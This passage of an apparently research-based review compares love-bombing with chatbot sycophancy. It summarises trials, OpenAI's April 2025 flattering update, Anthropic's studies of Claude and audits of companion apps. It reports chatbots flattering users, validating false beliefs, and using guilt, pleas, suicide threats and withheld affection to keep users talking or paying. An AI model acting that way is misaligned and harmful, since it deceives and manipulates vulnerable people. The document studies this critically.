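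Nass found a similar effect with computers. In an experiment that he and Yen describe, some people worked with a computer whose personality matched theirs from the start, while others worked with one that started out different and then changed to match. The second group liked their computer more and thought it more intelligent and helpful. Nass and Yen interpret the change as unspoken praise, because adapting to someone implies that their way is better.

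A sycophantic chatbot may do something similar without any plan. Du and colleagues note that language models often begin with a counter-argument and give in when the user pushes back. The user then feels they have won the chatbot over, possibly several times in an evening. Its praise may feel earned within a single conversation even if it is constant over a month. Sun and Wang's results suggest a limit to this, because their participants trusted a chatbot's change of position more when it came without compliments.

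### From liking to attachment

These experiments measured liking, mood, trust and intentions rather than attachment. Sun and Wang came closer with one question, which asked whether participants would feel a sense of personal loss if they could no longer use the chatbot, but participants answered it after only one short conversation.

Experiments on first impressions are fairly relevant to the start of love-bombing, because a guest at a first dinner, like a participant in a laboratory, is meeting strangers for a few hours. They are less relevant to a user who has talked to a chatbot every night for six months. By then the praise may have lost some of its effect through repetition, or the chatbot may have become part of the user's routine. Longer trials can detect such changes. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), for example, people assigned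 a sycophantic chatbot became less satisfied with their dealings with other people.

The experiments also left out much of what distinguishes love-bombing. Each flattered person had one flatterer, whether a computer, a shop or a fellow student, so the results can't show what happens when a dozen people praise the same guest. Their agreement might make the praise more believable, or it might make the guest suspicious. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, varied whether advice appeared to come from a person or an AI, but they too studied one adviser at a time.

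Participants also could not easily show the clearest early sign of attachment, which is going back for more, because the experimenter decided when the session ended. Fogg and Nass might have learned more about attachment by leaving the computer on afterwards and counting who stayed to play another round.

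## Randomised trials of flattering and affectionate chatbots

Since 2025, researchers have run much larger experiments with chatbots like those people use every day, some lasting weeks. They randomly assign people to a chatbot that flatters or one that doesn't, or to a warm or cold one. Random assignment makes the groups similar in loneliness, self-esteem and other traits, so if one group becomes more attached, the chatbot's behaviour is the likely reason.

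### One conversation with a chatbot that takes the user's side

Before running their experiments, Cheng and colleagues measured how often chatbots side with their users. Eleven language models, from companies including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. The team also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Other forum members had judged all the writers to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average.

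The experiments, published in Science in March 2026, involved 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, 1,605 people imagined being the person at fault in a dispute from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of their actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot for eight turns. The table shows how many points higher people rated a sycophantic adviser than a disapproving one, on scales from 1 to 7.

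| Rating | Imagined dispute, style of reply varied | Imagined dispute, apparent source varied | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of returning with similar questions | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.61 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Quality of the response | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.46 |

In the live chat, people who used the sycophantic chatbot rated their likelihood of returning 13% higher. They were also about 25% more convinced that they had been right in the conflict and about 10% less willing to repair it.

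Returning is one sign of attachment, but Cheng and colleagues measured only the intention to return, and people may intend to return to a useful chatbot without being fond of it. The comparison may also overstate the appeal of sycophancy. Since the other chatbot disapproved of the user, people may have been avoiding criticism as much as seeking flattery. The researchers had considered a neutral version but found that people often read neutral replies as approval.

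They also tested whether a friendly manner matters by varying the style of the reply as well as its verdict. Of 804 participants, some read a warm, informal, human-like message and others a machine-like one. Style had no significant effect of its own on trust, perceived quality or the wish to return. It mattered only in combination with sycophancy, which raised trust in the adviser's integrity less when the reply was also warm. Similarly, Sun and Wang found that their chatbot seemed least authentic when it both praised people and agreed with them.

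Another 801 people read identical replies, but the researchers told some that a person had written them and others that an AI had. People rated themselves 0.67 points more likely to return to an adviser they believed was human. But sycophancy increased the wish to return at least as much as believing the adviser was human did, and it changed people's views of the dispute about equally whether they believed the adviser was a person or an AI. This is the most direct comparison of human and machine flattery in any of these trials, and it suggests that the two work in much the same way. However, it covers only a single written reply that takes the reader's side, whereas recruiters who love-bomb a guest offer mostly praise and company.

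### Three weeks of agreement

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, by Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues, reports five studies with 3,075 people in the United States, all from early 2026. The researchers followed some participants for three weeks. They also included a neutral chatbot, which Cheng and colleagues had not done.

All the chatbots used GPT-4o with the same instructions about tone and style, and differed only in how they treated the user's views. The sycophantic chatbot affirmed them, while the neutral one offered several perspectives without taking a side. Because language models tend to validate users even when not told to, the team had a model edit the neutral replies to remove any remaining approval. Some of the studies also included a challenging chatbot that questioned the user's reasoning.

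Three short studies examined what people got from the sycophantic version. In the first, 228 people rated the kinds of support they wanted, and they valued care and validation much more from someone close to them than from an AI. In the second, 391 people discussed a personal problem with a chatbot. The sycophantic chatbot gave them more care and validation than the neutral one but was no better at providing information. In the third, 592 people had the same kind of conversation and then thought about discussing the problem with a friend, relative or partner. Those who had used the sycophantic chatbot expected to need slightly more effort to make themselves understood and felt less need to discuss the problem further.

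For the three-week trial, the researchers randomly assigned 1,364 people to the sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. The chatbot users had 12 conversations about situations in which they might be making a poor choice, such as refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep. The chatbot did not remember earlier conversations.

From the start, people felt more understood by the sycophantic chatbot than by the neutral one. The feeling grew over the three weeks with both chatbots, but only a little with the neutral one. No other rating that people gave after each conversation increased, and their mood and certainty about their views stayed level or fell slightly. The sycophantic group felt nearly as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives, with a gap of 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.56 points in the neutral group.

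The sycophantic group also had a weaker preference than the neutral group for asking friends and family, rather than the chatbot, for personal advice. The difference was 0.37 points on a seven-point scale, a small effect (0.19 standard deviations). If we picked one person at random from each group, the one from the sycophantic group would lean further towards the chatbot about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The difference appeared early and persisted, which looks more like a preference that forms quickly than a bond that deepens.

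People with the sycophantic chatbot also rated their satisfaction with real-world interactions slightly lower, at 5.51 out of 7 against 5.70 in the neutral group, but they did not spend less time with other people. The chatbot does not seem to have turned them against the friends and relatives they discussed. In an additional study of 1,099 people, a single sycophantic conversation did not make participants blame the other person more. Ibrahim and colleagues think human company became less satisfying by comparison because the chatbot offered the same feeling of being understood with much less effort. Their statistical analysis is consistent with this, but they did not control how understood people felt, so they can't rule out other explanations.

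This is a much weaker version of what Alexandra Stein describes in controlling groups, which cut members off from other sources of comfort. The chatbot users still saw their friends as often as before but enjoyed it a little less.

The researchers also had 500 people talk briefly with all three chatbots, without labels and in random order, and pick one to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was the choice of 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. The other 45% preferred a chatbot that did not flatter them, which fits the mixed reactions to sycophancy on Reddit.

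In the three-week trial, the strength of participants' social networks made no significant difference to any of the main outcomes, and neither did their agreeableness or prior trust in AI advice. This seems to conflict with the personal accounts, which mention loneliness repeatedly, but those accounts come from people who became intensely attached, while the trial measured a small shift in the average person. Loneliness could strongly affect who ends up spending ten hours a day with a chatbot even if it has little effect on who finds one slightly more appealing than before. The trial could also have missed a moderate difference, because comparing an effect between subgroups takes far more people than detecting the effect itself.

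### Four weeks of warmth

Kirk and colleagues varied the chatbot's warmth rather than its agreement. They identified a pattern in the internal activity of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B that made the model relationship-seeking. Adding this pattern as the model processed text made it joke, express feelings, claim to have had experiences and show an interest in the user. Subtracting the pattern made it formal and impersonal. They could also add or subtract half the pattern, which gave them five versions, from −1 (the most relationship-avoiding) to +1 (the most relationship-seeking). Users can often talk a model out of a personality set by written instructions, but they could not talk this one out of its manner.

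In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned each person to discuss emotional topics or debate government policy, and to use an AI that either did or didn't remember earlier conversations. A separate group of 1,506 people had one session and answered questions again about a month later.

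With five versions, the team could plot how outcomes changed with the dose (a dose-response curve). People's enjoyment, attachment and wish for future AI companionship rose with the dose, peaked at about +0.5, and were lower at +1, the most effusive version.

This result might suggest that recruiters overdo love-bombing, which is intense by definition, but it may apply only to machines. At full strength the AI claimed experiences it could not have had, and Kirk and colleagues compare people's reaction to the unease that almost-human robots can cause. A dozen smiling hosts at a dinner would not cause that kind of unease, though a guest might find them odd for other reasons.

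Commercial chatbots have been moving towards the most appealing level of relationship-seeking. The researchers gave 100 prompts to each of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and had another model score the answers for relationship-seeking on a scale from 1 to 10. The scores rose by 0.95 points a year. The median model from 2025 was about as relationship-seeking as the trial's AI would have been at a dose of 0.28, a little over halfway from its unmodified state to the most appealing version.

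#### Enjoyment and attachment

In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. In the twentieth session they still rated them higher, but by only 4 points. Kirk and colleagues attribute this partly to habituation, the weakening of a response as the same stimulus is repeated. However, people tired only slightly of the relationship-seeking versions, whose ratings fell by 0.17 points per session, or about 3 points over the month. The rest of the change came from ratings of the relationship-avoiding versions, which rose by 0.19 points per session.

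Once a week, participants also rated how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over, the trial's measure of separation distress. The relationship-seeking versions raised this distress by 6.04 points out of 100. They also raised participants' feeling that the AI understood them by 10.34 points, their reliance on it by 2.71 and their comfort in telling it personal things by 2.47.

Because the researchers assigned the versions at random, the six-point difference is good evidence that constant warmth can increase attachment even when it is never withdrawn. But the difference is small compared with average distress, which was somewhere between 42 and 50 points whichever version people had, so most of the distress did not depend on the AI being warm. Regular conversation, or a pleasant, paid routine, may have been enough to cause it.

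Distress also rose over the month, by 1.92 points a week across all versions and somewhat faster for the warmer ones. Most of this rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the AI altogether instead of only until Monday. The increase may therefore reflect a bigger loss rather than a stronger bond. This doesn't affect the six-point difference between versions, since everyone was about to lose the AI.

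The topic of conversation affected people's reliance on the AI more than the AI's manner did. Those who discussed emotional topics relied on it 8.61 points more than those who debated policy, about three times the effect of warmth, and the gap widened from 7.21 points in the first week to 10.06 in the fourth. This fits Reis and Shaver's model, in which closeness begins when someone reveals something personal. Participants clearly noticed when the AI remembered their earlier conversations, but this mostly didn't affect how much they liked it or how attached they became.

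#### The goodbye test

People may exaggerate their feelings on a questionnaire, so the researchers also tested whether participants would spend time saying goodbye to the AI. At the end of the study, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye or finish immediately for the same pay. Of those who had used the AI for a month, 44% said goodbye. They had reported average separation distress of 65.6 points, against 35.9 for those who didn't say goodbye, so the choice was clearly related to their feelings.

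The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after a single session. This implies that roughly 28% of people said goodbye to an AI they had met once, which must have been more out of manners or curiosity than attachment. The researchers did not randomly assign people to a month or a single session, so the difference might also have other causes.

The test gives only mixed support to the idea that warmth was responsible. Goodbyes were most common with the moderately relationship-seeking AI, but the coldest version also received many, and overall the warm and cold versions did not differ significantly. However, 15.8% of people felt more negative towards the coldest version after saying goodbye to it, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

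#### Wanting the AI more while liking it less

The researchers also looked at how each person's feelings changed. They used separation distress to represent wanting, and ratings of how likeable and engaging the AI was to represent liking.

| Change over four weeks | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Liked it more and wanted it more | 45.2% |
| Liked it less but wanted it more | 23.0% |
| Liked it less and wanted it less | 18.1% |
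| Liked it more but wanted it less | 13.8% |

Kirk and colleagues regard the 23% as showing signals of dependency, but this does not mean that nearly a quarter of the participants were becoming addicted. The categories depend only on whether each trend went up or down, so a slight rise in distress counts the same as a large one. The jump in distress in the final week would also have made wanting appear to rise in many people.

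The warmth of the AI explains only a small part of the 23%. One extra person fitted this profile for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking version rather than a relationship-avoiding one. Together with the reported odds ratio of 1.28, this implies rates of about 25% with the warm AI and 21% with the cold one, so most of the people who fitted the profile with a warm AI would probably have done so with a cold one too. The difference was larger when warmth and emotional topics were combined, with one extra case for every 11 people who discussed their feelings with a warm AI rather than policy with a cold one.

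After a month with a relationship-seeking AI, people were also more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, by 5.83 points out of 100. A single session had no such effect a month later, so repeated contact seems necessary to create this wish. The wish grew even though the warmer AI had not measurably improved people's emotional or social health.

### Why feeling understood rose in one trial and fell in the other

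In both of the longer trials, people felt more understood by the flattering or affectionate chatbot than by the alternative, but this feeling changed in opposite directions over time. It grew over three weeks with Ibrahim's sycophantic chatbot, while in Kirk's trial it fell by 1.70 points a week across all versions, and faster for the relationship-seeking ones.

| | Ibrahim and colleagues | Kirk and colleagues |
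|---|---|---|
| What the researchers varied | Agreement with the user, with the same tone throughout | Warmth, human-like behaviour and talk about itself |
| Topics | Personal dilemmas | Emotional topics or policy debates |
| Contact | 12 conversations in three weeks | Every weekday for four weeks |
| When people rated feeling understood | After each conversation | Once a week |
| Trend with the flattering or warm chatbot | Up | Down |
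| Trend with the neutral or cold chatbot | Up, more slowly | Down, more slowly |

The difference between affirmation and warmth probably explains part of the conflict. When a chatbot affirms a user's reasoning, it has to refer to what the user just said, so each new dilemma gives the user another reason to feel heard. Jokes, simulated feelings and stories about itself draw attention to the chatbot instead. They may be charming at first but seem like a routine by the fifteenth conversation. Reis and Shaver's model would predict this, since a listener's own stories don't show understanding or validate the speaker.

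This explanation fits the differences within each trial. The feeling of being understood grew faster with affirmation than with neutral replies in Ibrahim's trial, and faded faster with warm versions than with cold ones in Kirk's. But it can't explain why the feeling also changed in the comparison groups. People felt increasingly understood by Ibrahim's neutral chatbot, which offered no affirmation, and less and less understood by Kirk's coldest versions, even though these had little warmth for people to tire of.

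Some other difference between the trials must therefore explain their opposite results. It may be the topics, since half of Kirk's participants debated policy with an AI that argued for a set position, which gave it few chances to show that it understood them. They also talked to it more often, and the model was different. The questions differed too. Kirk and colleagues combined feeling understood with feeling connected to the AI and believing that it was aware of one's thoughts, and a sense of connection might fade even if people still feel understood.

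The two treatments also overlapped. On a standard test of sycophancy, Kirk's model scored 36.9% at a dose of −1.5 and 88.6% at +1.5, a slightly wider range of doses than the trial used. The warmer versions were therefore probably more sycophantic too, yet people felt less understood by them as the weeks went on. If affirmation normally makes people feel more understood over time, either Kirk's trial had too little of it or something else outweighed it.

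Cheng and colleagues varied affirmation and warmth separately in a single chatbot reply, and found that affirmation made people want to return while warmth made no significant difference. A single reply can't show which of the two wears off over time. Researchers could test this with a month-long trial in which four groups talk about the same topics, with affirmation and warmth again varied separately.

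### Trials of ChatGPT and Replika

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) summarises another large trial, run by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. Participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Some typed, some spoke with a voice with an engaging personality, and some with a more distant one. The researchers also assigned them personal topics, practical topics or no set topic.

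After adjusting for time spent, Phang and colleagues reported some differences between the groups, such as less emotional dependence with either voice than with text. But *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a revised report on the same trial, found no significant effects of the assigned conditions on loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence or problematic use.

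This is only weak evidence that an affectionate manner makes no difference. The text version produced more signs of affection than either voice did, so the engaging voice was not consistently the most affectionate option. The researchers first measured emotional dependence at the end of the first week, so they would have missed any attachment that formed in the first few days. Only 981 of the 2,539 people they recruited finished. If the people who dropped out were those who found the chatbot dull, the remaining groups would have looked more alike.

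The heaviest users in the trial became more dependent, but they chose how long to talk, so growing dependence may have led them to use the chatbot more. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) nonetheless treats this trial as the most direct evidence that emotional support from AI is path-dependent: trying it changes what people expect and makes them more likely to turn to it again. Kirk's trial is better evidence for that idea, because random assignment to a warmer AI increased people's wish for future companionship.

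Phang and colleagues also ran automated checks on more than 3 million real ChatGPT conversations. Most people rarely showed signs of emotional use, but a few showed them often. Among about 6,000 heavy users of the voice mode, these signs mostly stayed level or declined over time, but they increased in a small group. Such people could easily go unnoticed in a trial that reports only averages, and the users in the lawsuits against OpenAI may have been among them.

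In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) had 183 people spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika, a popular companion app, or playing word games, which involved no conversation. Overall, the chatbot had no significant effect on people's social health or relationships. But people with a stronger desire for company tended to see the chatbot as more humanlike, and those who saw it that way reported that it had a greater effect on their dealings with family and friends.

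These links are correlations, and people might have come to see the chatbot as more human because it had affected their social lives. The participants also had not sought a companion, and people who download Replika because they are lonely might respond differently. To isolate the effect of affection, the researchers would have needed to compare Replika with a colder chatbot.

*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) reports a smaller trial in which 89 people used ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi for five weeks to talk about stress, personal struggles and similar subjects. Their attachment to the AI increased, but their self-reported dependency did not. *Long-term Measurements* (2026), an overview of research on extended AI use, notes that controlled trials typically last only weeks, which limits how closely they resemble ordinary use.

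### Affection that stays constant

None of these trials made affection depend on what the user did, or withdrew it from some participants to see how they would react. Ibrahim's challenging chatbot and Kirk's cold versions kept the same manner from start to finish. When Kirk's trial ended, everyone lost access to the AI at once, so no group lost only the AI's affection.

The trials therefore can't show whether people would have become more attached to a chatbot that was sometimes cold, which would take a direct comparison. Constant affection did increase several signs of attachment, which counts against the strict view that a bond needs harm or fear. But the increases were small, and a supporter of traumatic bonding theory could reply that a six-point rise in sadness is about as much as kindness alone should produce.

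An experiment in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) comes closest to testing contingent affection. Participants chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then told it they were leaving. The researchers asked how the chatbot's reply to this farewell had made them feel, for example whether they were curious about what it would say next. The chatbot was responding to an attempt to leave, as a recruiter might. But 15 minutes is too short for much of a bond to form, and the chatbot had shown no earlier affection that it could withdraw.

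A suitable trial could give everyone a warm chatbot for two weeks, then randomly divide them into three groups. The chatbot would stay warm for one group, turn neutral for another, and alternate unpredictably between warm and neutral for the third. Researchers could then see who kept opening the app without being paid to. They would need about 400 people in each group to detect effects as small as those Ibrahim and colleagues found. They would also need to protect participants who took the change badly, as Kirk and colleagues did by giving everyone a button to end a conversation and report harm.

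## Records of how deployed chatbots flatter

Researchers set up the chatbots in the randomised trials to flatter people. Company reports, chat logs shared by users and audits of apps show how commercial chatbots behave, and sometimes why.

A chatbot could flatter its users because someone has a strategy of praising people so that they stay, pay or obey. It could also do so because of a company's commercial interest, since many companies earn more when users come back, even if nobody there plans to flatter them. Or the flattery could be a tendency learned in training that nobody chose. These causes can overlap, and calling chatbot flattery "unstrategic" rules out only the first.

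### How training on approval produces flattery

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains the models behind ChatGPT. It first trains a base model on examples of ideal answers. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, and the company rates them using several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The company then adjusts the model to make highly rated answers more likely.

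The result depends on how much each signal counts. Suppose the main signal measures accuracy and helpfulness, and the approval signal measures how much users like an answer. A user shares a weak business plan, and the model writes one frank answer and one flattering answer.

| | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main signal | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Approval signal | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Total if approval counts for 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
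| Total if approval counts for 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Training favours the frank answer as long as approval counts for less than a third of the total. Above that, it favours the flattering answer, and the model becomes more likely to flatter the next user. Nobody has instructed the model to flatter, and the developers may not notice that the balance has changed.

Approval can also enter training indirectly. Developers often train a second model, called a preference model, to predict which answers people would prefer, and use its predictions as a reward. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found that a preference model explicitly trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers still sometimes preferred answers that could undermine a user's judgement. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the general problem as models exploiting "quirks in the human evaluators"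 to look better without being better.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o. The company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and had changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. But in an early assessment, OpenAI said that together they had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

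Before the release, some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy among its release checks, and its other tests looked good. So did a trial with a small number of users, which the company judged by their ratings, their choices between answers and their patterns of use. It decided to go ahead because those users seemed to like the model. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and on Monday the company began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o. (It removed GPT-4o altogether much later.)

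OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first explanation, blamed the flattery on too much emphasis on short-term feedback. Both posts are the company's account of its own mistake, and neither includes internal records that could rule out a deliberate plan. But the quick reversal fits an accident better than a plan, unless OpenAI dropped the plan because of complaints.

OpenAI could end up with a flattering chatbot without planning to, just by repeatedly choosing what users liked. Users' approval influenced the update twice, first as a reward in training and then as the reason for releasing it. A recruiter can also learn which compliments work by watching how guests react, but usually knows that the compliments are meant to recruit them.

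### Sycophancy and attachment in conversations with Claude

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has published two large studies of ordinary chatbot use. Language models did most of the reading in both studies, to protect users' privacy.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) began with a million conversations from March and April 2026. Filtering for unique users left about 639,000 conversations, including about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do about something in their own lives. The researchers then used a model to check whether Claude was willing to disagree, kept to its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved, and spoke frankly.

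By this standard, Claude was sycophantic in 9% of the guidance conversations. The rate was 25% when people asked about relationships and 38% when they asked about spirituality. Conversations about relationships were only 12% of the total but, on these figures, about a third of the sycophantic ones. In these, Claude might agree that a partner was in the wrong after hearing one side of the story, or help someone read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

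Claude was also sycophantic in 18% of conversations where people pushed back, compared with 9% where they didn't. At the recruitment workshops, by contrast, the guest was the one under pressure to give way. People may push back most on subjects where Claude is already more sycophantic, so pushback might not explain the whole difference between the two rates.

The second study came closer to measuring attachment. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from a single week in December 2025 to find ones that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. They also rated signs of attachment, because they expected attached users to be at greater risk. The table gives approximate rates from Anthropic's summary.

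| Attachment | What it looked like | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | Comfortable routines, with the user's self-worth independent of Claude | 1 in 150 |
| Moderate | "you understand me better than anyone" | 1 in 450 to 500 |
| Severe | "I don't know who I am without you" | 1 in 1,200 |

Severe attachment was therefore rare, but at the same rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 83,000 that showed severe attachment. The number of people affected would probably be smaller, since a very attached user may start several conversations a day. The rates also cover all uses of Claude, including programming, so they reveal little about people who use a chatbot mainly for company.

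Sharma and colleagues looked more closely at 3,850 conversations in which users were moderately or severely dependent on Claude, and found signs of separation distress. Many of these users were upset when Claude was unavailable, and some worried about reaching their message limit or losing a conversation. Most still had some support from other people.

The study links sycophancy more clearly to false beliefs than to attachment. When Claude risked distorting someone's view of reality, it most often did so by validating what the person already believed, with words such as "CONFIRMED" or "EXACTLY". Users typically asked for this validation and then built further claims on it. Anthropic emphasises that users seek validation and Claude goes along with them. That interpretation suits the company, but it identifies a difference from love-bombing, in which the hosts offer praise unprompted.

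People also gave more thumbs-ups than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe potential for distortion. Their ratings fell below the usual level when they appeared to have acted against their own values on Claude's advice. But people who appeared to have acted on false beliefs still rated the conversations highly. A company that trained a model on such ratings could therefore reward it for the validation that misled these people. People who rate conversations may not be typical users, but OpenAI's update relied on the same kind of feedback.

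### Chat logs from users with delusions

Averages over a million conversations are a poor guide to the few people who become most involved. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots, many of them from a support group. Their logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. A language model labelled the messages, and in a sample of 560 its labels matched the researchers' 78% of the time.

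The researchers give the share of chatbot messages with signs of sycophancy as more than 80% in one part of the paper and more than 70% in another. The lower figure averages the rates of the 19 participants, which may explain the difference. Both figures use a broad definition that includes restating what the user said to signal understanding, which occurred in 36.3% of chatbot messages and isn't necessarily flattery. A better measure of flattery is the 37.5% of messages that attributed grand importance to the user or their ideas. One chatbot told a user that an idea was the kind that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP".

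All 19 users expressed friendship or a similar bond with the chatbot, and 15 expressed romantic interest. Some feared that "their" chatbot would disappear and created rituals and coded messages to carry its personality from one session to the next. One user who suspected the chatbot of lying decided to stay, writing that "a better and true friend wouldn't just turn their back after one fight".

When either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. Moore and colleagues adjusted for how far through the conversation each message came, as a proportion of its length. But a message halfway through a 200-message conversation always has 100 messages after it, whatever its content, so the result shows little more than that romantic messages were more common in long conversations. Romance may have prolonged them, but people who were already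 attached may also have talked for longer and been more romantic.

The chatbots often returned affection. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was about seven times as likely as usual to do the same within the next three messages. A model that has learned to match its user's tone could produce this pattern without any plan to keep the user talking.

The researchers chose only logs with signs of delusion, so the logs can't show that these 19 people received more flattery than others. Comparing them with equally long logs from people who came to no harm would help. If the chatbots in those logs were just as sycophantic, flattery alone could not explain why these 19 people were harmed.

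### How sycophantic recent models are

By Anthropic's measurements, its models have become less sycophantic but are still sometimes sycophantic. To reduce the tendency, the company wrote artificial conversations in which users pressed Claude to agree with them about a relationship. Claude wrote two answers to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against the company's written principles instead of by users' approval, so an unwelcome answer could get the higher grade.

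The company then gave its new models parts of real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. On relationship questions, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6. In one conversation, a user wanted praise for their writing and then an estimate of their intelligence based on it. The older Sonnet 4.6 flattered the user excessively, while the newer Mythos Preview said it didn't have enough information to judge. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't tell how much of the overall improvement came from the new training data, because the models also differed in many other ways.

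In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 had "markedly improved" on sycophancy compared with Sonnet 4.6, but gave slightly more "wet blanket" answers, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising.

The evidence on OpenAI's models is older and comes partly from outside the company. After withdrawing the April 2025 update, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. But Moore and colleagues found that GPT-5, a later model that accounted for about 12% of their conversations, still showed sycophancy. The Reddit complaints that Noshin and colleagues collected also date from after the withdrawal.

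These findings don't support a ranking of the models in use in late 2026. Anthropic used its own models to grade its models. Its 9% can't be compared with the 70% or 80% in Moore's logs because the definitions and users differed. The most recent measurement is from June, before several newer models came out. The safest conclusion is that sycophancy has fallen in at least one company's models and that developers can reduce it further.

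Tests may also miss how chatbots respond to their most involved users. *DelusionEval* (2026), which introduces a test of chatbot behaviours linked to delusions, argues that collections of ordinary chats don't capture the long, emotional exchanges of vulnerable people. A model might pass a test of short questions but still become sycophantic after two hundred messages.

Less sycophancy would not necessarily mean less attachment either, because a less sycophantic chatbot can still be warm.

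### Companion apps that try to keep their users

Companion apps, which offer friendship or romance with a chatbot, provide the strongest evidence of something like a strategy. Julian De Freitas and colleagues tested six of these apps for *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played a user who exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot and then said goodbye. Two of the researchers judged whether the chatbot's reply to the goodbye used emotional manipulation to prolong the conversation.

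| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The most common tactic for keeping users in the conversation was to suggest that they were leaving too soon. Other chatbots implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot, hinted at something interesting still to come, or described grabbing the user by the arm. They did this after only four exchanges, so the tactics did not depend on a relationship built up over time.

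Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, shows that a companion chatbot can let people leave. The researchers therefore suggest that an app's purpose influences how it responds to a goodbye. But the audit recorded only the chatbots' replies, so it can't show that anyone designed the pleas. On several of the apps, people talk to characters, many of them created by other users, and a clingy reply may come from a character's description or from romantic fiction in the model's training data. The apps' sources of income don't fully explain the differences either. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried advertising, but Chai's rate was less than a quarter of the rate for either of the others.

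In their 15-minute experiment, the same researchers tested whether such replies keep people chatting. The 1,161 participants received either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative replies. Those who received the polite farewell stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent an average of 0.23 messages. Those who read "before you go, I want to say one more thing" stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Those who read a more emotional plea, "I exist solely for you, remember?", stayed for only 42 seconds.

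Curiosity and anger helped explain why people kept writing, while enjoyment and guilt did not. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, and in about three-quarters of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave. Some people were just being polite, so the extra messages were poor evidence of attachment. In a further experiment, the tactics also made people more inclined to quit the app, so a company that relied on them might lose users in the long run.

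Longer relationships can involve stronger pressure. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who had been in a romantic relationship with a chatbot, 13 of whom shared parts of their conversations. One woman's companion repeatedly asked whether she really loved it and would not accept her answer when she swore she did. When another woman tried to end her relationship with a Character.AI companion, it threatened to kill itself. A different user had based that companion on a mentally ill character from a book, so the threat may have come from the role rather than a general policy of the app.

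Needy behaviour also appeared outside companion apps. When a man told his ChatGPT companion that he was tired of studying, it replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He asked what it was worried about, and the conversation turned from his tiredness to the chatbot's supposed fears.

Chatbots can withdraw affection, as one participant's experience shows. When she argued with her companion on an app called BIMOBIMO, it would angrily block her, and she had to win it back. The arguments quickly used up her free messages, and she then had to pay for more. This pattern resembles the alternation of warmth and coldness in theories of traumatic bonding, and she was still in the relationship when the researchers interviewed her. But she also described receiving affection and validation from the companion, and a single case can't show whether the quarrels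 strengthened her attachment or she stayed in spite of them.

Chen and Hiniker interpret these behaviours as designed to keep users. Their interviews show what users experienced but not what the companies intended, and 16 people are too few to show how common such treatment is. Some participants had posted publicly about their relationships, so they may be unusual. Even so, constant and unconditional warmth describes ordinary assistants such as Claude better than it describes every companion app.

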